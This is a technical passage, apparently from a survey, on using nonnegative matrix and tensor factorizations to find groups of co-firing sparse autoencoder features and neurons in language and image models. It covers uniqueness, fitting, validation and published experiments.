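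The number of components matters more than in SVD. An SVD with 21 components contains the SVD with 20, so a researcher can find the components one at a time, subtracting each from the data before looking for the next. Qi and colleagues prove that this procedure never gives a best nonnegative approximation with two or more components when every entry of the array is positive. SAE records are full of zeros, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but there is no reason to expect the components of a 20-component factorization to stay the same when another is added.

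### Testing the fixed profile

All of these guarantees assume that CP is a suitable model. Borsoi and colleagues write each slice of the array in a form that makes its main assumption clear. In the notation used above, layer ℓ is

X_ℓ ≈ W D_ℓ Hᵀ

Only the strengths in D_ℓ can change between layers, so the proportions of a component's features must stay the same.

Suppose the two-layer example has a third layer, where B has strength 1 and A gains feature 3, which changes its feature loadings from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). CP now needs two components to describe A, one for its original features at all three layers and one for feature 3 at layer 3. Both have A's context loadings, so the k-rank of the context axis is 1 and the decomposition is no longer unique. Leaving out the shared context loadings, A has at least two descriptions:

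(1, 1, 0) ∘ (1, 1, 1) + (0, 0, 1) ∘ (0, 0, 1)

(1, 1, 0) ∘ (1, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 1) ∘ (0, 0, 1)

One split of A's feature-by-layer table describes a constant group with a late addition, while the other describes an early group that gives way to a larger one. Neither has negative loadings, so the nonnegativity constraint rules out neither. B, A's context loadings, and A's full feature-by-layer table are still unique. Reporting the table without splitting it avoids an arbitrary choice. A block-term decomposition can treat such a table as a single unit because it allows each component to have a rank above one.

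In this example, the change is easy to detect because the rows of layers 1 and 2 all lie in a plane, while the rows of layer 3 leave it. A change within the plane is harder to detect. Suppose that at layer 3 A instead gains all of B's features, giving it loadings of (1, 2, 1). The map from layer 1 to layer 2 leaves A unchanged and doubles B, while the map from layer 1 to layer 3 turns A into A + B and leaves B unchanged. Applying the first map to A and then the second gives A + B, but the reverse order gives A + 2B. If CP held with two components, both maps would only rescale A and B, so the order wouldn't matter.

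Volker Strassen turned this idea into a lower bound on the number of components. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are square n × n slices and T₁ is invertible, Koiran gives the bound as

rank ≥ n + ½ rank(T₂T₁⁻¹T₃ − T₃T₁⁻¹T₂)

Keeping only contexts 1 and 2 and features 1 and 3 makes the slices 2 × 2. The matrix in brackets then has rank 1, so the array needs at least 2.5 components, and therefore at least three.

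Noise would make almost any real record fail these exact tests. It is more practical to compare CP with NMF on the stacked layers, where each component has separate feature loadings at every layer. With the same number of components, the best stacked fit is always at least as good as the best CP fit, because stacked NMF has more freedom. If CP does nearly as well on documents held out from both fits, the fixed profile is a reasonable assumption. If CP does much worse, the groups probably change between layers.

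There seem to be no published tests of this kind on SAE features. The closest evidence is the layer switching that Lawson and colleagues observed, which is discouraging for token-level records. Pooling over contexts might reduce the problem, but it might also hide real changes in a group's features.

### Tucker decomposition

The Tucker decomposition, introduced earlier as a more flexible alternative to CP, doesn't fix these profiles. With core array G and context, feature and layer lists a, b and c, it is

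X(i, j, k) ≈ Σ G(p, q, s) a_p(i) b_q(j) c_s(k)

The sum runs over every choice of p, q and s. CP is the special case in which each axis has the same number of lists and G is zero except where p = q = s. If a group's features change between layers, a Tucker decomposition can pair one context list with several feature lists, but its description is larger. With 100 context lists, 100 feature lists and 10 layer lists, the core has 100,000 entries, whereas a CP decomposition with 100 components has 100 strengths.

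The extra freedom also removes CP's uniqueness. Saha, Barbarino and Gillis (2025), in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions*, restore it by requiring nonnegative lists with enough zeros, though the core itself can have negative entries. Their simplest result concerns matrices, which a Tucker decomposition writes as X = U G Vᵀ. The code example shows what this can add to NMF. Let the context lists be (1, 1, 0, 0) for JavaScript and (0, 0, 1, 1) for Python, and the feature lists be (1, 1, 0) for general code and (0, 0, 1) for Python. The core is then:

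| | General code features | Python feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript texts | 1 | 0 |
| Python texts | 1 | 1 |

This decomposition reproduces the record exactly, and we don't have to choose between a hierarchy and two separate groups. Saha and colleagues prove that this kind of decomposition is unique if both sets of lists have anchors and the number of lists on each axis equals the rank of X. Both conditions hold here.

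Anchor contexts are more plausible in this model than in NMF because an anchor text needs to belong to only one kind, and that kind can use several groups of features. However, the theorem requires equal numbers of text kinds and feature groups. This is restrictive because three languages and ten topics could produce 30 kinds of text from only 13 groups of features. Saha and colleagues note that the result extends to some cases where the numbers differ.

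If the lists are only sufficiently scattered, the decomposition can still be unique with an added minimum-volume rule, which here minimizes the absolute value of det(G). Saha and colleagues extend the approach to three or more axes. One version requires sufficiently scattered lists on all three axes, equal numbers of context and feature lists, and no more layer lists than either. At least one layer's slice must also have rank equal to the number of context lists, and a slice along another axis must have rank equal to the number of layer lists.

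The layer lists would need zeros too. With five lists, each must be zero in at least four layers, which is plausible in a 26-layer model if some groups are active only in early or late layers. CP doesn't require these zeros, so it may be the better choice when groups keep the same features but are active to some extent in every layer. Saha and colleagues prove their theorems only for exact decompositions and leave the effect of noise to later work.

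## Fitting a factorization and testing it on planted structure

Even when a factorization is unique, the standard algorithms may not find it. They start from random loadings and improve them step by step, and they can stop at a poor solution that looks like a good one. The clearest way to test a method is to plant known groups in artificial data and see whether it recovers them.

### One set of loadings at a time

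Finding the context loadings W and the feature loadings H together is hard, but finding either one is easy if the other stays fixed. Alternating nonnegative least squares therefore solves for the best W with H fixed, then for the best H with W fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling.

With H fixed, each context is a separate small problem. Suppose the current feature loadings are (1, 1, 0) for component A and (0, 1, 1) for component B, and a context has activations (2, 3, 1). The best strengths a and b satisfy

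2a + b = 5

a + 2b = 4

The numbers on the right are the products of the context's activations with A and with B. The numbers on the left are the products of A and B with themselves and with each other. The solution is a = 2 and b = 1, which reproduces the context's activations exactly.

For a context with activations (1, 0, 0), the same method gives a = ⅔ and b = −⅓. Since b can't be negative, the algorithm sets it to zero and solves again for a, which gives a = ½. Keeping a = ⅔ with b = 0 would fit slightly worse.

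Multiplicative updates never produce a negative number in the first place. They multiply each loading by a ratio:

W ← W ∗ (XH) / (W HᵀH)

Here multiplication (∗) and division are entrywise. The ratio compares how well a component matches the data with how well it matches the current approximation. For the context (2, 3, 1), starting from a = b = 1, the first update gives about (1.67, 1.33) and the second about (1.79, 1.23), so the loadings slowly approach (2, 1). Each update is simple, but many may be needed. A loading that reaches exactly zero stays there, even if a positive value would fit better.

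Nonnegative CP alternates between three sets of loadings. In the algorithm that Eswar, Hayashi and colleagues (2019) describe in *PLANC*, updating the context loadings begins with this sum for every context i and component r:

M(i, r) = Σⱼ Σₖ X(i, j, k) bᵣ(j) cᵣ(k)

To update the context loadings, the algorithm computes how well each context's activations match each component's feature loadings b and layer loadings c. It also makes a small table of inner products between the components' feature loadings and another for their layer loadings, and multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The rest is the same least-squares problem as in NMF. The algorithm then updates the feature loadings, followed by the layer loadings, and repeats the cycle.

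Computing M takes most of the time, whichever rule then updates the loadings. Sparse storage reduces the work because zeros add nothing to the sum. The record of a million tokens described earlier has 426 billion cells but only about 520 million nonzero activations. With 100 components, the matrix version of this step, XH, needs about 52 billion multiplications instead of 43 trillion.

The approximation X̂ usually has few exact zeros, so the algorithm must also avoid writing it out in full. It can calculate the squared error as

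‖X − X̂‖² = ‖X‖² − 2⟨X, X̂⟩ + ‖X̂‖²

The middle term sums the products of matching entries in X and X̂, so X̂ has to be computed only where X is nonzero. The last term can be computed from the small tables of products between components.

### How the loss treats zeros

Squared error is not the only choice. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) loss for an activation x and a prediction m is

x ln(x/m) − x + m

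If x is zero, the loss is simply m. The two losses penalize different mistakes:

| Activation | Prediction | Squared error | KL loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.62 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Squared error is most sensitive to the strong activation, which the model underestimated by a fifth. KL loss puts more weight on the feature that fired when the model predicted almost no activation. It also penalizes small nonzero predictions for zero cells more heavily, and these penalties add up when almost every cell is zero. Doubling a feature's activations and predictions quadruples its squared error but only doubles its KL loss, so strong features dominate the fit less under KL loss.

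Minimizing KL loss amounts to assuming that each cell holds a Poisson count with mean m. *On Tensors, Sparsity, and Nonnegative Factorizations* (2011) argues that a Poisson distribution explains the zeros in sparse counts much better than a normal distribution does, because the zeros correspond to events that were very unlikely to occur. Its algorithm, CP-APR, extends multiplicative updates to arrays with any number of axes and includes a way to avoid getting stuck when an entry is wrongly set to zero. Researchers have since fitted Poisson CP models to documents, email and health records, according to *Tensor Decompositions for Count Data that Leverage Stochastic and Deterministic Optimization* (2022).

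For SAE features, the natural count is the number of tokens in a context on which a feature fires. But the Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, and features fire in runs, which makes their counts more variable than the model assumes. KL loss also works on activation strengths, but because these aren't counts, it no longer corresponds to a Poisson model. It may be best to try both losses and see which predicts new text better.

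### How many components, and are they real?

The best possible fit never gets worse as components are added, so the fit alone can't show how many to use. A better test is to hide some cells, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. The error on hidden cells usually falls at first, then levels off or rises as extra components start to fit noise. In sparse storage a blank cell means zero, so the software must mark hidden cells separately.

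About 99.9% of the cells in a token-level record are zero, so a model that always predicts zero would be right about nearly all of them. A more informative score measures whether, for a given feature, the model gives higher predictions to hidden cells where the feature fired than to those where it didn't. Comparing cells within one feature prevents the model from scoring well just by predicting higher values for common features.

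Holding out whole documents avoids leaks between neighbouring tokens, but the fitted model has no context loadings for those documents. The researcher can estimate these loadings from half of the features and then predict the other half. Near-duplicate features should go in the same half, or the test will be too easy.

Agreement between random starts is another check. Since the order of components is arbitrary, the researcher has to match the components of two runs, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For CP, multiplying the similarities on the three axes gives a pair a high score only if it agrees on all of them. If the runs fit equally well but have different components, the data don't determine a single answer. But agreement doesn't show that the components are correct. SVD gives the same components every time, apart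 from signs and ties, and in the earlier small example they were mixtures of A and B.

Runs from different random starts also use the same texts, so they can't show whether the groups depend on the sample. Splitting the documents in half and factorizing each half tests this. The halves contain different contexts, so only the feature loadings, and any layer loadings, can be compared.

All of these scores need a baseline from data without groups. Shuffling each feature's activations across contexts independently preserves its firing rate and strengths but destroys its links to other features. If the tensor has a layer axis, all of a feature's layers should follow the same shuffled order to preserve its layer profile. Components from the real data should predict hidden cells better, and agree more closely between halves, than components from the shuffled data.

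This baseline can be too easy to beat. Long texts activate more features than short ones, and shuffling removes that difference too, so a component for "long text" would look like a discovery. With on/off data, a stricter baseline makes many thousands of swaps that preserve both the number of contexts for each feature and the number of features in each context. For example, if context 1 has feature A but not B, and context 2 has B but not A, the two contexts exchange those features. Shuffling only among texts in the same language would similarly test whether the groups reflect more than language.

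With an extra axis, the number of components may matter less. *On Large-Scale Dynamic Topic Modeling with Nonnegative CP Tensor Decomposition* (Ahn, Eikmeier and colleagues, 2020) compares nonnegative CP with two ways of applying NMF to data that change over time. One of its artificial arrays has 10 time steps, 20 survey questions and 30 people. Half of the people follow one pattern throughout, and the other half switch patterns after the fifth step. CP showed changes of this kind more clearly than the NMF methods. With slightly too many topics, the NMF methods often fitted the extra ones to noise, while CP's performance did not get much worse.

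This is probably because CP has fewer loadings with which to fit noise. In that array, each CP component has 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 loadings, while an NMF component with shared question loadings and separate loadings for each person at each step has 20 + 300 = 320. The advantage depends on the planted patterns having the form that CP assumes. A small dense array is also a much easier case than an SAE record.

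### Evidence from neuroscience

*Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales* (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applies CP, under the name tensor component analysis, to neural recordings whose axes are neurons, time within a trial, and trials. A component's neuron loadings describe a group of cells, its time loadings describe how the group's activity rises and falls during a trial, and its trial loadings show slow changes such as learning. Features, token positions and prompts could serve as the corresponding axes in a templated experiment.

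The method has been applied to artificial neural networks, to the prefrontal cortex of rodents in a maze, and to the motor cortex of macaques learning to use a brain-machine interface. The artificial networks are the closest to a planted test because researchers can inspect every connection. The true components of the animal recordings are unknown, so those results show that the fitted components can be informative but not that they are correct.

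The fixed-profile problem also arises in neuroscience. Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that looking only for fixed patterns across neurons can miss sequences in which different neurons fire at different times. Each component in their method has loadings on one axis and a full table for the other two. For SAE records, a component could have a strength for each context and a table of features by layers, so its features could change from layer to layer. The method might suit groups that break CP's assumption, but the tables have many more numbers to fit.

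### Planted habits in user embeddings

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger planted test, based on online shopping, in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*. They invented 75 "behavioral modes", or kinds of shopper, such as dog owners or marathon runners, and gave two to six of them to each of 100,000 imaginary users. A language model wrote matching purchase histories with some unrelated purchases mixed in. Another model turned each product name into a vector, and each user's embedding was the average of the vectors for their purchases. The researchers then compressed the embeddings, mostly to between 16 and 128 dimensions, which forces the modes to overlap more.

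They trained an SAE with 300 features on the embeddings and compared it with NMF, FastICA (a standard form of independent component analysis), PCA and k-means, which sorts users into clusters. They counted a planted mode as recovered if one of a method's directions had a high enough cosine similarity to the mode's average embedding, where 1 means the directions are identical.

| Embeddings | Cosine required | SAE | FastICA | k-means |
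| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged products, 16 dimensions | 0.8 | 47% | under 47% | 69–74% |
| Averaged products, 128 dimensions | 0.8 | 98% | under 98% | 69–74% |
| Averaged products, 256 dimensions | 0.7 | 100% | 95% | 79% |
| Trained transformer, 256 dimensions | 0.7 | 97% | 59% | 52% |

PCA recovered at most 9% of the modes at a cosine threshold of 0.7 in averaged embeddings of 16 to 128 dimensions and none in the transformer embeddings. With a 64-dimensional transformer, the SAE recovered 97% at a threshold of 0.5 and 71% at 0.7, while FastICA recovered none at either. NMF recovered fewer modes than the SAE at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 and at every size from 16 to 128 dimensions.

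This doesn't tell us much about NMF on SAE features, because the study factorizes embeddings, not SAE codes. Embeddings contain negative numbers, so the researchers had to shift them upwards before applying NMF, and its components had to reproduce the shift as well as the modes. NMF, FastICA and PCA also had no more components than the embedding had dimensions. With 16 dimensions, they could match at most 16 of the 75 modes (21%) one to one, while k-means had 75 clusters and the SAE had 300 features. SAE codes are already nonnegative and have thousands of columns, so neither problem would apply.

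A closer comparison is the topic model LDA, a relative of NMF with KL loss, which Kozaczuk and colleagues fitted to the raw purchase counts. They scored each method by the cosine between a user's estimated and true mixture of modes. LDA scored 0.37, while on the transformer embeddings an SAE scored 0.58, FastICA 0.53 and PCA 0.25. A nonnegative factorization of sparse counts therefore found some of the planted structure. LDA scored lower than the SAE and FastICA, but this may be due to the different inputs rather than the method.

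The study also offers some direct support for grouping. The SAE often split one mode across several features, so the median correlation between a feature and its best-matching mode was only about 0.35 with 128 dimensions. Merging features that pointed in similar directions raised it to about 0.70. However, the merging did not use the features' co-activation.

A more relevant test would start with a real SAE record, shuffle it to remove its groups, and plant new ones of known size and strength. This would keep the firing rates realistic and show how weak a group can be before NMF or CP misses it. There seem to be no published tests of this kind.

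### Co-occurrence can defeat the SAE first

Even a perfect factorization can only use the features that the SAE finds. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* suggests that an SAE has trouble with concepts that often occur together. Its recovery theorem requires ρ to be much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of concepts and ρ is the largest share, over all pairs of concepts, of one concept's data points that also contain the other.

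A simulation tested this limit with 256 planted concepts in 48 dimensions and three concepts active in each data point. The limit is then 1/16, or about 6%, and the share of concepts that the SAE recovered fell sharply as ρ approached it. With 16,384 concepts, the same formula gives a limit of 0.8%.

The theorem covers only concepts that rarely occur together, while factorization looks for features that often fire together. The SAE may therefore distort the groups that a researcher hopes to find. But the limit applies to a simplified training method and randomly chosen directions, so it is not a cutoff for real SAEs. It also applies only to concepts in the same activation vector, so concepts that share a document but not a token, such as base64 letters and digits, don't violate it. This is another reason to look for groups at the level of contexts.

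If two concepts always occur together, no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. This extreme case may matter less, because a single feature for both concepts would already represent the group. Concepts that occur together often but not always are harder to handle.

### Would another SAE give the same groups?

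Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same feature in another SAE using either encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the others.

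Many of the unmatched features still made sense, so a readable feature is not necessarily reproducible. One unmatched feature fired on abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, while its closest partner in the other SAE fired on short fragments of words.

Agreement between seeds depends heavily on the training settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained from three seeds on Pythia 70M, whose activation vectors have 512 entries. With 64 active features per token, about 64% of features had a match in both other SAEs. This fell to 56% with 128 active features and 3% with 256. The matches are unlikely to be accidental, because no feature had a match when they randomly rotated the other dictionary. Matched features also tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90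 in the two sparser settings.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, training on five million tokens brought reconstruction close to that of the large run, but only 2% of features met a strict criterion for matching the large run's features, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. They prove that more data will make the features agree if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its features. The uniqueness problem therefore arises when training the SAE as well as when fitting the factorization.

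A group of features might recur across SAEs even when its members do not, provided the group covers the whole subspace they span. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The features that almost never recurred still spanned much the same subspace from one SAE to the next, which suggests that the SAEs represent the same subspace with different axes. In artificial data with planted low-rank features, SAEs also recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

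Unstable features also fired less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and removing them had little effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions. Dropping rare features before factorizing would probably remove many unstable ones, though Paulo and Belrose also found unmatched features that fire often. Lim and colleagues offer a more targeted filter based on six measurements from a single SAE. With 64 active features per token, it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

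Even with one fixed SAE, the set of active features can change in ways that a nonnegative factorization handles badly. If the components for "shovel" and "yellow" add, the word "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should keep its features and gain some. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 series of phrases, adding up to five adjectives to a noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun switched off, and the share grew with each adjective. Wide enough SAEs did behave additively on artificial data made from known directions, so the problem isn't inherent in SAEs, but it is unavoidable in designs that keep a fixed number of features active, because any new feature must displace an old one.

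NMF can't subtract, so it must either treat the lost features as error or use separate components for shovels with and without a description. A record that covers several layers may lose fewer features, because about 60% of those lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself.

Uniqueness doesn't protect a factorization from any of this, because it applies to one particular record. Suppose one SAE has two features that fire together in two contexts, while another SAE splits the second feature in two:

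| | SAE 1: feature 1 | SAE 1: feature 2 | SAE 2: feature 1 | SAE 2: feature 2a | SAE 2: feature 2b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Context 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If features 2a and 2b have the same direction as the original feature 2, both SAEs reconstruct the activation vectors equally well. The first record has rank 1 and a unique factorization with one group. The second has rank 2 and a unique factorization with two groups, because each group has a context and a feature that the other lacks. Each factorization is correct for its record, and checking whether random starts agree would not reveal the conflict between them.

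A researcher can look for such conflicts by training several SAEs and factorizing each one's record separately. The features differ between SAEs, but the contexts are the same, so the context loadings can be compared directly. In this example, the context loadings of the second SAE's two groups, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to those of the first SAE's group, (1, 1). Each group also has a direction in the model's activation space, which is the sum of its features' decoder vectors, weighted by their loadings. All three groups have the same direction, so the second SAE has divided one group by context.

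## Nonnegative factorization of real network activations

Nobody knows the true groups in a real network, so researchers judge a factorization by whether people can interpret its components and whether changing a component alters the network's output as expected. Most of this research factorizes the activations of neurons rather than SAE features, and it began with work on images.

### Image models and early work on text

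Many image classifiers suit NMF because their ReLU neurons never have negative activations. Each layer of such a network has a grid of positions, with the same set of neurons, called channels, at every position. Positions can stand in for tokens, and channels for features. In 2018, Deep Feature Factorization stacked the positions from several images into one matrix, and its NMF components marked parts that the images had in common. In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues added a recursive step in their method, CRAFT. If a component seemed to mix several ideas, they factorized activations from an earlier layer to separate them.

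In 2021, Ruihan Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and clustering as ways to explain an image classifier's decisions. They used both computed scores and human subjects, and found NMF's components the most interpretable. But people easily recognize parts of a picture, so the result may not carry over to groups of text features.

PandA (Oldfield et al., 2023) applied a tensor method to image generators, factorizing activations by channel and position together, with nonnegative loadings on the positions. One set of loadings described parts of the picture and another described appearances, so the researchers could edit one part while leaving the rest mostly unchanged. Any appearance could combine with any part, which makes the method closer to a Tucker decomposition than to CP.

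For text, Zeyu Yun and colleagues learned a dictionary in 2021 for the activation vectors of BERT, an early transformer, across its layers. Barez and colleagues describe the method as similar to semi-NMF, because the coefficients must be nonnegative while the dictionary's directions can have negative entries. SAEs have the same form, so the work was a forerunner of them. It factorized activation vectors rather than a record of which features fire.

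### Groups of neurons in a language model

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, factorized the MLP neurons of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time. Their matrix A has a row for each neuron and a column for each token:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z holds a component's neuron loadings, and each row of Y holds its token loadings. Neurons in these models can have negative activations, which rules out plain NMF. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in Z, so a component can raise some neurons' activations and lower others, but it requires the token loadings in Y to be nonnegative.

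The method also limits the number of neurons in each component. At each training step, it keeps the largest 1% of loadings by absolute value in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, that leaves about 143 of 14,336 neurons. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, the limit was 5%. The fitting alternates between solving for Z by least squares and applying a multiplicative update to Y.

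Besides making components easier to read, this limit on neurons rules out many alternative factorizations. Semi-NMF with two or more components never has a unique solution without an additional constraint. The exchange that makes nested components ambiguous in plain NMF works here for any two components, because neuron loadings can be negative. The limit blocks most such exchanges, since subtracting one component's neuron loadings from another's usually adds neurons to the second. SAE activations are never negative, so a researcher could apply plain NMF to them and would depend less on such a constraint.

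The researchers used only 200 sentences as training data. They picked 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. From these sentences they extracted 100, 200, 300 or 400 components per layer. The components found in Llama include one for the word "resonate", one for setting up rules or institutions, and one for historical records.

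### Do the components match concepts?

To score a component, GPT-4o-mini first described what its strongest tokens had in common. It then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. The researchers took the cosine similarity between the component's neuron loadings and the neuron activations on each token, kept the highest value in each sentence, and averaged over the sentences. The concept-detection score is

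log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

A component that responds equally to both kinds of sentence scores zero. More than 75% of the components scored above zero. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the scores use the natural logarithm, the typical ratio was about 20 in the first layer and 1.6 in the last. Using more components usually raised the scores, though in layer 12 of Gemma it lowered them.

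The components scored about as well as features from large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and sometimes better. This comparison may slightly favour semi-NMF, because its components came from sentences that illustrate clear concepts, while the SAE features were a random sample of 100 per layer from much larger dictionaries.

Semi-NMF also scored better than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences. But an SAE is hard to train on so little text. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs and found that features fired too widely when the sparsity penalty was weak, and many never fired when it was strong. The result is good evidence that semi-NMF works with very little data, but not that it would beat an SAE when data are plentiful.

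### Do they steer the model?

In the steering test, the researchers added a component to the model's activations while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried both signs, because a component might suppress a concept instead of promoting it, and seven strengths, chosen by how far each shifted the model's predictions. With eight samples for each setting, this gave 112 continuations per component. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and, on the same scale, for fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is zero if either rating is zero. Each component received the score of its best setting.

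The comparison also included difference-in-means, a supervised method that averages the activations over 72 sentences about a concept and subtracts the average over 72 unrelated sentences. Semi-NMF steered better than the SAEs at every layer tested in Llama and Gemma, and it often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though the supervised method starts with a description of the concept.

The absolute scores were low, however. A continuation rated 1 for both concept and fluency would score 1, but semi-NMF in Llama averaged 0.10 in layer 0, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in layer 31. The scores also varied widely between components, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in layer 23. The ratings seem reasonable, since they had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on 50 examples.

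In later layers, the concept descriptions came from the tokens that each direction most promotes or suppresses, so the test partly checks whether adding a direction promotes the tokens already known to go with it. This makes the test easier to pass, but it does so for every method in the comparison.

Unfortunately, the study doesn't compare semi-NMF with SVD. The researchers left out PCA and ICA because earlier work had found them worse than SAEs in causal tests. That is a weak reason to skip a baseline, as PCA has beaten SAEs in some tests of where a model stores information, according to Barez and colleagues. SVD appears only as a way to choose the starting values for semi-NMF:

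| Starting values | Detection, layer 0 | Detection, layer 18 | Steering, layer 23 | Steps to converge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.99 | 2.35 | 0.45 | 3,325 |
| SVD | 2.76 | 2.26 | 0.41 | 2,474 |
| k-means | 2.55 | 2.45 | 0.47 | 1,484 |

The differences in detection and steering are small compared with the variation between components, which is reassuring about the quality of the fit. However, different starts could reach the same average score with different components, and the study doesn't report whether the components matched.

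### Merging fine components into broader ones

Shafran and colleagues also factorized the components themselves. After finding A ≈ Z₀Y₀, they applied semi-NMF to the neuron loadings:

Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁, so A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y₀

Z₁ has fewer columns than Z₀, and every fine component must be a nonnegative sum of Z₁'s columns, so related fine components tend to share some of those columns. The researchers repeated this step to go from 400 components to 200, 100 and 50, then adjusted all the levels together to reduce the error on A.

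They tried it in GPT-2 Small on 200 sentences about units of time. Components for single weekdays merged into broader ones for the middle and the end of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general, which is the reverse of feature splitting. One intermediate component responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend".

All seven day-of-the-week components share a core of neurons. Saturday and Sunday share more neurons with each other than with the other days, and each day also has neurons of its own. SVD would handle this badly because it requires orthogonal components, and components with a large shared core aren't orthogonal.

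To test the neurons' effects, the researchers amplified different groups of them in GPT-2 Large, again after "I think that". They measured the change in the logit of each weekday, which is the score that the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Amplifying the shared core raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons had a much more specific effect:

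| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Changes for the other six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Friday | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Sunday | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Of the 42 changes for other days, 40 were negative. The two exceptions were between adjacent days, with Thursday's neurons slightly raising Wednesday and Saturday's raising Sunday. This is some of the best evidence that a factorization can find groups that a language model uses, though it covers one small family of concepts and one prompt.

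The weekday example also shows how hierarchies can make a factorization non-unique. The first factorization includes the shared core in all seven weekday components, while the recursive one gives it a separate component. The code example has the same ambiguity, since general code features could belong to the Python group or to a separate parent. The intervention shows that the core and the individual neurons have different effects, but this is compatible with both descriptions.

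Any recursive factorization produces a hierarchy, so the researchers ran a broader check on 873 sentences about 50 everyday nouns and their parts or subtypes. They used two levels, with 500 and 200 components, and linked each broad "parent" to the fine "children" that contributed most to it. For each child, they took the ten tokens whose logits it raised most and counted how many were among the parent's top 50. On average, a parent's top 50 included 46% of its children's tokens in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen children. Children of the same parent promoted almost entirely different tokens, so the parents weren't just grouping duplicates.

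However, some of this overlap is expected because the fitting step builds each parent from a weighted sum of fine components, so adding the parent to the model should promote some of the same tokens as adding its children. A stricter baseline would merge random sets of fine components into artificial parents and measure their coverage.

### How far this method could go

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, write that NMF yields interpretable parts and is unique under conditions such as separability. Besides the trouble with negative activations, they object that NMF doesn't explicitly encourage sparse components and becomes computationally demanding with large dictionaries. They consider semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small tests but note that systematic large-scale comparisons are lacking. Shafran and colleagues likewise leave the extension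 to thousands of components for later work.

These objections are weaker when the input is a record of SAE features. The record is already sparse, and the SAE has already found a large dictionary, so the factorization only needs to find a much smaller number of groups.

The neuron study shows that a partly nonnegative factorization of one layer can find interpretable groups of neurons. It doesn't use SAE features or a third axis, and it can't show whether a group persists across layers.

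### NMF on the SAE features of an image model

The most direct example of NMF on SAE activations comes from an image generator. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released Paint With Ember, a tool that lets people edit a picture by changing a model's activations. According to *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, the generator, SDXL-Turbo, divides the image into a grid of 256 patches at the layer Goodfire studied, and these patches play the role of tokens. An SAE represents each patch using an average of ten of its 10,240 features, so one image gives a matrix of 2.6 million entries, of which about 2,560 are nonzero.

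NMF then groups features that are active in the same patches. Three to eight components usually divided a picture most intuitively. NMF split one image into three components, which a language model labelled as background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field. Users can move a component by changing its patch loadings, or turn a sailboat into a larger ship by changing its feature loadings.

In one example from Goodfire, no single SAE feature represented a whole cat's head, though some represented cat eyes, close-up cat faces and the fur around them. Painting with the NMF component that grouped these features produced a cat's head, while painting with only its top feature produced a strange creature. In many other components, one feature dominated, so grouping features presumably added little.

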